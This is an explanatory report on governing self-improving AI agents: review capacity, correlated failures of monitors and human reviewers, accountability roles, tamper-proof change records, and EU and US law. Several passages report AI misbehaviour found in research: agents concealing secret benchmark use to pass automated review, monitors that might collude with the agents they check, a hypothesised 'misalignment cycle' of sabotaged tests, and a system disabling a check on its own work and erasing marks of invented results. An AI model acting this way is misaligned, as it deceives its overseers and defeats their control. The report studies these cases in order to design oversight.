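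A warning also has to lead to action. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the response time into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. If the shop decides in advance which findings require stopping the agent, the person who sees one can stop it without waiting for a meeting.

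Reviewers may also have too little time. People at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week, and Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a surge of 5,000 flags would take years to clear at that rate, although staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. The shop would have the same problem on a smaller scale if it moved from sampled review to full approval, because review would take 333 hours instead of 50. Self-generated changes can usually wait, so the shop should let them queue, or limit how many the agent may propose, rather than ask reviewers to read nearly seven times as fast.

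### Why miss rates rarely multiply

An operator can reduce the number of missed faults by adding layers of checks, but it is easy to overestimate the benefit. Suppose an automatic check and a human reviewer each miss 30% of harmful changes. Multiplying the two rates gives 9%, or about 2 of the 20. The correct formula is

share missed by both = share missed by the check × share of those that the reviewer also misses

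Multiplying the two overall miss rates is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the reviewer catches the faults the check missed as often as any others. Usually some faults are harder for every layer to catch. Suppose half of the harmful changes are easy, with each layer missing 10% of them, and half are hard, with each layer missing 50%. Each layer then misses 30% overall, but 1% of the easy changes and 25% of the hard ones get past both layers. That is 13% of all harmful changes, compared with the 9% that multiplication would suggest. With three such layers, the share is 6.3%, more than twice the 2.7% that multiplication would suggest.

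Layers can also fail together because they share information or training. If the tests, the AI reviewer and the human reviewer all rely on the agent's explanation of its change, one misleading explanation can make all three fail. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, or even collude with them. In one of Ganesan's autonomous runs, all three machine checks missed a scoring program that scored results in the wrong direction.

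An agent may also tailor its work to pass a particular check. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that worked on safety problems and had to pass an automated review before running a method. The study excluded 2.4% of the results for cheating, and some of these agents had concealed a rule-breaking step, such as secret use of benchmark data, to pass the review. A check that works well on honest mistakes may do much worse when an agent hides what it did.

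In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, 110 commands got past both the automatic check and the human testers. If the two had failed independently, about 100 would have. The difference is small only because the testers caught so few commands.

The safest approach is to measure how often the monitors and human reviewers together miss a flaw. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout an AI company's agent activity and reporting the share that neither catches. This gives the combined miss rate without assuming that monitors and people miss flaws independently. Other fields already run similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the examiner already knows. People who suspect a test may be more careful than usual,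 so the measured miss rate is probably somewhat too low.

Apollo Research has run such tests on automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

The shop can make its layers less likely to fail together by choosing ones that use different evidence. Replayed conversations test what the new version does, a person can judge whether the new policy makes sense, and refund totals show what happened afterwards. Three AI reviewers built on the same model would probably add much less protection.

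### How AI companies describe their own stages

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is the source of the six-level scale on which Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26% of its research and development. Epoch AI divided AI research into more than 60 tasks and gave each a level, based on its own judgement:

- 0: AI adds nothing
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up
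- 2: AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything
- 3: AI does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the results
- 4: AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output
- 5: AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement

More than 90% of the work that Anthropic measured was at level 3 or above. The scale describes who does the work much more than how well anyone checks it. At level 4 a person approves the output, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require that person to understand it. A reviewer who approves everything unread would fit the definition as well as a careful one. One agent can also be at several levels at once. During threshold review, the support agent works at roughly level 4 on the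 350 changes that people approve and level 5 on the 650 that nobody reads.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, published a different scale in July 2026, "Steps of AI Adoption", with five steps numbered 0 to 4. According to Rentier Digital's summary, AI touches nothing important at step 0, and a person works alongside one agent at step 1. Bodkin and colleagues describe steps 3 and 4. At step 3, development is automated and people manage by exception, stepping in only when something unusual comes up. The safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, hundreds or thousands run at once, and people set the overall intent. Cherny wrote that Anthropic was at step 3 and pushing toward step 4.

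Managing by exception resembles threshold review because people concentrate on the cases a check has flagged. But if they look only at those cases, they can't learn what the check misses, so the shop's schedule adds a random audit of unread changes. Bodkin and colleagues object that neither of the upper steps tests whether people still understand the work.

Anthropic also teaches customers a process of this kind in *Closing the loop on metrics*. A monitoring agent picks up a bug report and takes the repair through planning, building, testing and review without a person starting any phase. Between phases, a fixed check or an adversarial AI reviewer determines whether the work continues or goes to a person. A company that used this process for self-generated changes would also need a rule that sends high-consequence changes to a person, whatever the AI reviewer decides.

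Pistillo and colleagues estimate that safety reviewers at the largest laboratories see less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. They estimate that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Sampled review at the shop covers 15% of changes, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one code change can involve many transcripts, and engineers may review the finished code separately. Still, reviewing so small a share can provide useful assurance only if the automatic monitors select the transcripts that most need human review.

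### The dispute over mandatory human approval

In March 2024, a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, a list of limits for AI development. One limit is that AI must not replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and take part. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

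Read literally, this rules out threshold review, because 650 of the support agent's changes take effect without individual approval. Under a looser reading, approving the whole plan would be enough. The statement also applies the limit to exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so its signatories were probably thinking more of successor models than of changes like new greetings. Bodkin and colleagues read it more strictly in another respect and consider approval meaningless if the person doesn't understand what they are approving.

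*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. The researchers picked the most promising output at each stage by hand but did not edit it. With the organisers' permission, they submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored high enough for acceptance, but the researchers withdrew it as planned, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had agreed on rules for such work.

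The company Recursive wants to build AI that improves itself. The system in its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes an idea, tests it, checks the result for cheating and random variation, and chooses the next experiment. It set records on three benchmarks and cut the training time for one small language model from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. A company statement in Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* describes closing this loop as a way to automate the scientific method.

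Speed is one reason to remove people, because the slowest step limits the whole process. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that were true of an entire research project, removing the wait would make it five times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because experiments also take time and work on the project can continue while a session waits. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also expected human oversight to limit the early stages of automation.

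Faster research could also make AI safer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers holds back alignment work. Their agents outperformed people on one open problem, how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI systems are also sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

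Clune co-founded Recursive, helped develop The AI Scientist, and has called for more work on AI safety. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune argues that superintelligent AI could cure diseases and relieve poverty, that humanity will build self-improving AI in any case, and that people who care about safety should therefore help build it. Clune adds that self-improving methods can search for models' failures and help repair them.

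These are reasons to build self-improving AI, but none of them requires removing human approval. A company could search for failures automatically and still have a person decide whether to release the repaired model. The claim of inevitability is also a weaker objection to the IDAIS proposal than to one laboratory's decision to abstain, because the proposal calls for international coordination that would bind competitors too. Clune could reply that such coordination is unlikely and that a laboratory that waits for human approval will fall behind less careful rivals.

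The best argument for automation is that human reviewers are often bad at the job. In the experiments described earlier, programmers missed most silent defects, and an automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did. Requiring approval from such reviewers might slow the work a great deal while preventing few problems.

The evidence for automatic review is also mixed. Yamada and colleagues compared their Automated Reviewer with human conference reviewers. On papers from 2025, both had a balanced accuracy of 66%, a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad papers, but they made different errors. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of the good ones. Human reviewers accepted 17% of the papers they should have rejected and rejected 52% of the good ones. In an acceptance gate, the Automated Reviewer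 would therefore have a catch rate of about 48%, compared with 83% for human reviewers. A rejected paper is usually mediocre rather than harmful, and the two groups judged different sets of papers, but the comparison shows that reviewers with the same accuracy can differ in how well they work as safeguards.

Recursive's results support automation where success is easy to measure. The company chose its benchmarks partly because they had clear scores, little random variation, and tests that it could strengthen against cheating. Even so, it had to remove minor cheats from the previous best public solution to one benchmark for a fair comparison. Tests for whether a new model is honest or a refund policy is fair are much harder to write.

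Pistillo and colleagues also worry that a misaligned AI system that approves changes could influence the training of its successor, sabotage the tests meant to expose the misalignment, and pass it on to a more capable model. They call this a "misalignment cycle". Nobody has shown such a cycle in practice, but these mistakes would be difficult to reverse, and AI reviewers from the same line of models might not notice them. A person who understands the change provides a check with different weaknesses.

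The case for mandatory approval is therefore much stronger for a laboratory's decisions about frontier models than for the shop's changes. At the shop, reviewers would spend 217 hours a month reading the 650 changes above the threshold and would stop 3.5 harmful ones, most of them minor and easy to undo. A laboratory makes far fewer decisions about training a new frontier model or using it internally, and a wrong one could do great damage. Even a slow review of those decisions is a small burden compared with the damage it might prevent.

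Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies publish a list of such non-delegable decisions, including large training runs, internal deployments and the shutdown of agents. Companies would also plant flawed proposals to measure how often the responsible people overrule them, and disclose any case in which an agent made a non-delegable decision itself. Senior staff still make the most consequential decisions, but according to the report, frontier companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. Chan and colleagues note that governments may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement.

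Any such list will be hard to write well. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who fears that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it was meant to prevent. For example, if the rule covered only training runs above a certain size, a company could split a large run into several smaller ones that need no approval.

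## Assigning responsibility inside the organisation

Under threshold review, 650 of the support agent's changes take effect each month without anyone having written or read them. If one causes a loss, the shop can't discipline the agent, and its managers may blame whichever employee was closest to the problem. To prevent this, the shop has to decide in advance who is responsible for what. Bodkin and colleagues assign accountability to whoever directed the work and accepted the results. When changes are accepted automatically under a threshold, that person is whoever set the threshold, because choosing the rule means accepting every change it allows.

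### Four roles

| Role | Decides | Answers for | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | The agent's goal and limits, the acceptable risk, and the hours available for oversight | A goal that rewards bad changes, missing limits, or too little time for review | Managing director |
| Accountable owner | Which changes of one class take effect, and by what rule | The rule, its upkeep, and the repair of any harm it lets through | Head of customer service for refund rules, lead engineer for ordinary changes |
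| Auditor | Which accepted changes to examine | Carrying out the planned audits and reporting the results | A member of the finance staff |
| Person on duty | Whether to stop the agent or restore an earlier version | Acting promptly on a warning | Duty manager |

Someone has to be responsible for the agent's goal because the acceptance gate can't correct it. If the managing director rewards the agent only for high ratings, it will keep proposing easier refunds even if reviewers keep rejecting them, and eventually one will pass.

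In a small company one person may hold several roles, but nobody should audit changes that they accepted. The accountable owner can stop the agent at any time but won't always be available, so whoever is on duty needs the same power. They should not have to ask first, because a harmful change does damage until someone removes it, while a needless stop means a few hours of slower service. Restarting the agent should require the accountable owner's agreement.

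### What an accountable owner needs

An accountable owner needs authority, time, information and an adequate understanding of the system. Authority means being able to reject a change, pause the agent and restore an earlier version without the consent of a team whose bonuses depend on the agent. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators set a similar standard for the experts who check a bank's statistical models. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026, describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

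The shop can calculate whether an owner has enough time. The 50 high-consequence reviews take nearly 17 hours a month. If the head of customer service has two hours a week for them, they can read about 26 a month carefully, and the other 24 will either wait or go through unread. The lead engineer doesn't read individual changes, but somebody has to be free to do the roughly 47 hours of labelling needed to reset the threshold.

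The owner needs some information that the agent did not write, such as refund totals, complaints and audit findings, because the agent's explanation of a bad change will often sound reasonable.

Adequate understanding is harder to define. Bodkin and colleagues note that regulations already certify the knowledge of people who operate nuclear plants or manufacture medicines. The principles behind those industries are better understood than those behind AI, but the shop can still expect its lead engineer to explain what the confidence score measures, which harmful changes it would miss and what would make it unreliable. A comprehension audit can test whether the engineer is able to explain these things.

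An owner who lacks any of these should tell the managing director in writing. The managing director then has to supply what is missing or suspend that class of changes.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the idea to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation.

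At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators turned off backup pumps during an accident and made it worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the cooling-water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The accident began with a blockage in a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

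Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. American news reports still concentrated on the pilots.

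In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver, who was there to take over in an emergency, did not brake in time. Within days, the local police chief would not rule out charges against the driver but suggested that Uber was probably not at fault.

All three systems had people overseeing them, but none of these people was in a good position to prevent the accident. The plant operators could override the machinery but had the wrong information. Elish thinks the pilots had enough information to recover, but the cockpit design and years of mostly watching the autopilot made that information hard to use. The safety driver could brake, but people are bad at monitoring a machine for hours and then taking over within seconds.

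The shop could easily create a similar job. Suppose an engineer presses a button each week to install a batch of about 150 changes that nobody has read. Reading them would take 50 hours. The engineer's name would be attached to every harmful change, even though the engineer had no realistic chance of finding it.

### Preventing misplaced blame

It is better to record the rule that accepted each change and the person who set it, and to list the engineer only as the installer, than to add a second signature, which would only put another person in the engineer's position. The organisation can also test any approval job by planting a fault and giving a competent person the usual information and time to find it. If that person can't find the fault, or can't stop the release after finding it, the organisation should redesign the job or stop calling it approval.

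It may also help to finish an investigation before blaming anyone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and its technicians largely escaped blame. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. This is only one case, and the technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, which may explain the outcome just as well.

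The idea of a crumple zone can become an excuse, because almost anyone who works with a complex system can say they lacked control. Elish also cites Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of technology and ethics, who used the Therac-25 to illustrate the "problem of many hands", because so many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it was hard to say who was responsible. The shop can reduce this problem by giving each class of changes exactly one accountable owner. The owner also has a duty to report a lack of time or information, so someone who knew for months that they could not review the refund rules properly, and told nobody, is partly at fault. Blaming them is fair only if managers don't punish people who do report.

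### The change record

To trace a harmful change to the right person, the shop needs a record made when the change was accepted. This is an illustrative entry for a change to the skill that handles damaged parcels:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposer and version | Support agent, version 40 |
| Change | Stop asking for a photograph before sending a free replacement |
| Evidence | Customers who did not have to send a photograph gave higher ratings |
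| Checks run | 200 replayed conversations and a review by a separate model, with a confidence score of 0.93 |
| Approver or rule applied | Threshold of 0.90, set by the lead engineer on 1 February |
| Parent changes | The original damaged-parcel skill, from version 12 |
| Rollback point | Version 40 |

The agent may write the evidence field, but the harness should fill in the rest. If the agent listed the parent changes itself, it could leave some out, so the harness should work them out from the files the agent read and edited. In ActiveGraph, Nakajima's log-based system, each log entry similarly records what produced it and can point to the earlier entry that caused it. In a demonstration with 671 entries, a reader could trace the statements in a finished investment memo back to the model requests behind them. A trail like this can't show whether a human approver understood a change, so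 the shop should also record the reviewer's reasons and how long the review took.

The system must not be able to edit this record. The Darwin Gödel Machine removed the marks that would have exposed its invented results, and the support agent could do similar damage by accident. While shortening old entries to save space, it might delete a rollback point or replace "threshold of 0.90" with the name of the engineer who installed the batch. An innocent employee could then be blamed and have no way to prove otherwise.

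The organisation should keep the log on a system that the agent can't write to, and the auditor should hold a copy. Making the log accept only new entries is not enough protection if the agent can alter the file that contains it. The accountable owner should not be able to edit the log either, since they have an obvious motive to do so. Anyone who finds a mistake can add a correction as a new entry.

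The threshold also needs its own record. Manheim and Homewood propose a short form for documenting any method of supervision, covering the risks it addresses, what people do, the conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. For the threshold, one condition would be recent labelled data, and one possible failure would be not catching a type of fraud absent from the test conversations. If the lead engineer and the managing director both sign the form, neither can later claim that the threshold was supposed to stop everything.

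### Named supervisors in finance

Financial regulation is a useful model because it already identifies the people responsible for automated systems. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, proposed requiring firms to register the people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying trading algorithms, and those who supervise that work day to day (US Securities and Exchange Commission [SEC], 2016). FINRA announced the SEC's approval in June 2016.

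This rule only partly suits a self-improving agent. If the software writes its own modifications, no person is primarily responsible for writing them, so only the day-to-day supervisor can be named. Without enough time, information and authority, that supervisor would take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

An article in the National Law Review recommends the same approach for companies with highly autonomous AI. A senior person would be responsible for the system, with the authority to pause it and enough understanding to know when to do so. Written procedures would describe how the company monitors the system, when it sends activity to a person and who reviews that activity. The article also suggests requiring documented human approval before a model modifies itself. If the shop did this for every change, it would again need 333 hours of review a month, so for ordinary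 changes it would make more sense to approve the plan that governs them.

The article credits this kind of supervision with helping markets absorb new technology for decades, but it doesn't separate the effect of naming supervisors from that of fines and other rules. FINRA's *Algorithmic Trading* page warns that a reasonable supervision programme may not prevent every failure. Trading firms also answer to an outside regulator, whereas the shop's managing director could quietly ignore the shop's own rules.

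Banking has a more detailed system, but its main guidance leaves out the AI systems that most resemble the support agent. The Federal Reserve guidance, which is not enforceable, advises banks to identify the individuals responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model. Internal auditors then check whether this process is rigorous, without repeating the validation. But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide how to control them through its own governance. It therefore covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that rewrites its own instructions.

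By October, US regulators were asking banks how they approve and track AI agents' actions and how they could shut the agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is named after the US government's new term for AI. It covers who monitors a system and who is accountable for it, but places no new requirements on banks. In a footnote, the OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that "a human", whom it does not name, reviewed, edited and approved it.

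Two of the framework's ideas would be useful at the shop. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may consider whether the people overseeing a high-consequence system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a bank may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. By this standard, if the support agent improved a refund rule without approval, the accountable owner would still have to explain how the change got past the gate.

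### Tracing one harmful change

Suppose the change in the sample record proves harmful. Dishonest customers discover that they no longer need a photograph and claim replacements for undamaged parcels. The change takes effect in version 41 and carries over into the next twelve weekly versions. Over those 13 weeks, the agent sends 260 unnecessary replacements at $25 each, for a loss of $6,500. These figures are illustrative.

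A warehouse worker notices stock running low. The duty manager switches off the damaged-parcel skill within an hour and asks staff to handle those claims themselves. Restoring version 40 would also discard about 2,700 changes from the twelve later versions, nearly all of them harmless. The change records show that four later changes built on the faulty one, including one that offers a replacement before the customer asks. Staff remove all five changes and test the result as a new version, in case other changes also depended on them.

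The lead engineer is responsible for the threshold. The shop expected about five harmful changes to pass unread each month, so one getting through does not prove that the engineer did anything wrong. But in February the share of ordinary changes passing unread rose from 68% to 75% without a known cause, and the shop's rules required a new threshold after any unexplained rise of more than 5 percentage points. The engineer did not set one. Staff later labelled a sample from that month and found that the threshold should have been 0.94. The change scored 0.93, so it would have gone to a reviewer with a 70% chance of catching it. The engineer is therefore responsible for part of this loss. If the change had scored 0.96, the engineer would still be responsible for neglecting the threshold, but not for the loss.

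The auditor answers for the audits. The weekly samples had only a 6.5% chance of catching this change in the month it was accepted, so the auditor was not at fault for missing it in those samples. The auditor was supposed to read the agent's complete instructions every month. They did so in March but overlooked the missing photograph, and they have to explain why. They skipped the April and May readings because the managing director assigned them to count stock, and they reported this at the time. The managing director therefore answers for those two readings.

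The managing director also answers for the agent's goal, which rewarded high ratings and took no account of fraud, and for the list of high-consequence changes. That list included refunds but not free replacements, although both cost the shop money. If it had included replacements, a person would have had to approve this change whatever its score. The managing director also accepted a risk of about five harmful changes a month. Customers and regulators may have legal claims against the company, whichever employee was at fault.

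The engineer who installed all 13 versions is not responsible for any of this. If the shop dismissed the engineer and closed the case, the list would still omit free replacements, the threshold would still be out of date, and the auditor would still be counting stock.

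## Legal accountability for self-generated changes

The shop's rules determine which employee is responsible for a change, but they don't bind regulators or courts. Some laws impose duties before any harm occurs, and others determine who pays for the harm afterwards. How both apply depends on which company built the AI system, which uses it and which controls its changes. Suppose the shop bought its support agent from a software developer instead of building it, so that two companies could be responsible for the changes the agent makes to itself.

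### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places most of its duties on providers. The definitions here come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. In the example, the developer is the provider and the shop is the deployer. If the shop had built the agent for its own use, it would be both.

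The strictest rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness. An agent that answers questions about parcels almost certainly falls under lighter rules, such as the duty to disclose that people are dealing with an AI. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, that duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But a self-improving agent could drift into the high-risk class. For example, if it started to decide which customers may pay in instalments, it would be judging their creditworthiness.

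The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules. A system that is on the market before its date may stay there without meeting the rules until its design changes significantly. A self-improving system could therefore lose this exemption by changing its own design. The regulation does not specify whether many small changes can add up to a significant one.

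### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. A provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

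- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

An accountable owner needs much the same abilities. But Article 14's list is more about how a system operates than how it changes, and the article does not require a person to approve each change, so threshold review could probably comply. The article also sets no minimum catch rate. Reviewers could have all five abilities whether they catch 70% of harmful changes or 20%, although a regulator might argue that catching 20% is not effective oversight. No regulator has had to decide this, because the rule does not apply yet.

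Other articles deal with change more directly. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The support agent arguably creates this kind of feedback loop when it pursues high ratings by granting easy refunds. Article 17 requires written procedures for managing modifications and a framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is short for a self-improving system, because a harmful change could still be in use after the provider has deleted the log that shows where it came from.

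### Changes planned in advance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. If the system later undergoes a "substantial modification", it needs a new assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using it (Article 43(4), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

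The European Commission's *Recital 128* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system's algorithm and performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment. The provider must also describe the changes in the instructions for use. The exception resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

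It is unclear how much of a self-improving agent's work this exception covers. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a reworded prompt well. But it also lists a change of software architecture among the changes that may require a new assessment, and a rewritten payment tool may be closer to that.

It is also unclear how precisely the provider has to describe the changes. A provider can't list its agent's changes in advance, so it would have to set limits on them, such as which files the agent may edit, which tests each change must pass and how much performance may change. This would be a sensible reading of "pre-determined", but a regulator could reject it as too open-ended. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's study of substantial modification, describes the EU as still implementing the Act.

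### When a modifier becomes the provider

A company that did not build a high-risk system can still acquire the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which this happens to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
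- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently. In all three, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

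Article 25 is written for modifications made by a person or company. If the support agent starts to decide who may pay in instalments, the shop can argue that it modified nothing, and the developer can argue that the shop set the agent's goal and permissions. Under the article, it is unclear which of them changed the intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by the provider's instructions and sales materials, so an agent's behaviour could move far from it before anyone formally changed it.

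### Laws for developers of the most advanced models

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system is on the market or in service, or to systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. These exclusions cover most AI research inside a laboratory. They could also cover an agent that helps train its developer's next model, even though its changes may matter far more than those made by a shop's agent.

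Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties. They must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

In the United States, the closest equivalents are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious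 injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires a published framework, but it allows only 72 hours for incident reports, rather than 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. An agent that makes 1,000 changes a month makes about 100 in 72 hours and 500 in 15 days.

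Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and would make outside scrutiny compulsory, whereas METR has depended on the companies' consent. But a year is a long time between audits, since METR's review of Anthropic was already two models behind when it was published.

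The part of the California law most relevant to self-improvement covers developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months. The law does not require a person to approve the changes a model makes, so a laboratory could comply while its agents modify their own tools without review, as long as it describes its safeguards accurately and follows them.

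None of these state laws would help the shop. Its agent could cause thousands of wrongful refunds without coming near a catastrophic risk.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires manufacturers to pay compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if they were not at fault. It covers products that enter the market or go into service from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to govern older products.

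Under the European Union's directive, software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to continue learning or acquire new features after sale. Under recital 32, which guides interpretation of the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

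Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. This exception matters for self-improving agents because almost all of their harmful changes arise after sale. A manufacturer has control if it makes a change or consents to one and, under recital 19, for as long as it can still supply updates. A developer that runs its agent in the cloud would therefore usually stay responsible for the agent's later changes.

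A developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone during the whole period of the developer's control, regardless of what the company itself knew. In 2025, researchers published a case in which the Darwin Gödel Machine disabled a check on its own work, so a developer would struggle to argue that this kind of failure was undiscoverable. Member states may also restrict this defence.

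The directive has its own definition of a substantial modification, which follows the relevant product safety rules where these define the term. Where they don't, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Under recital 40, a substantial modification that results from an AI system's continuous learning counts as a new launch on the day it happens. This restarts the ten-year period in which injured people can bring claims. It may also bring an agent sold in 2025 under the new directive if the agent substantially modifies itself in 2027, but no court has ruled on this.

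Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property that its owner uses exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. A purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination is not enough by itself. These limits rule out claims for most of what could go wrong at the shop. A customer who never receives a refund, for example, has no claim, although ordinary contract law may help.

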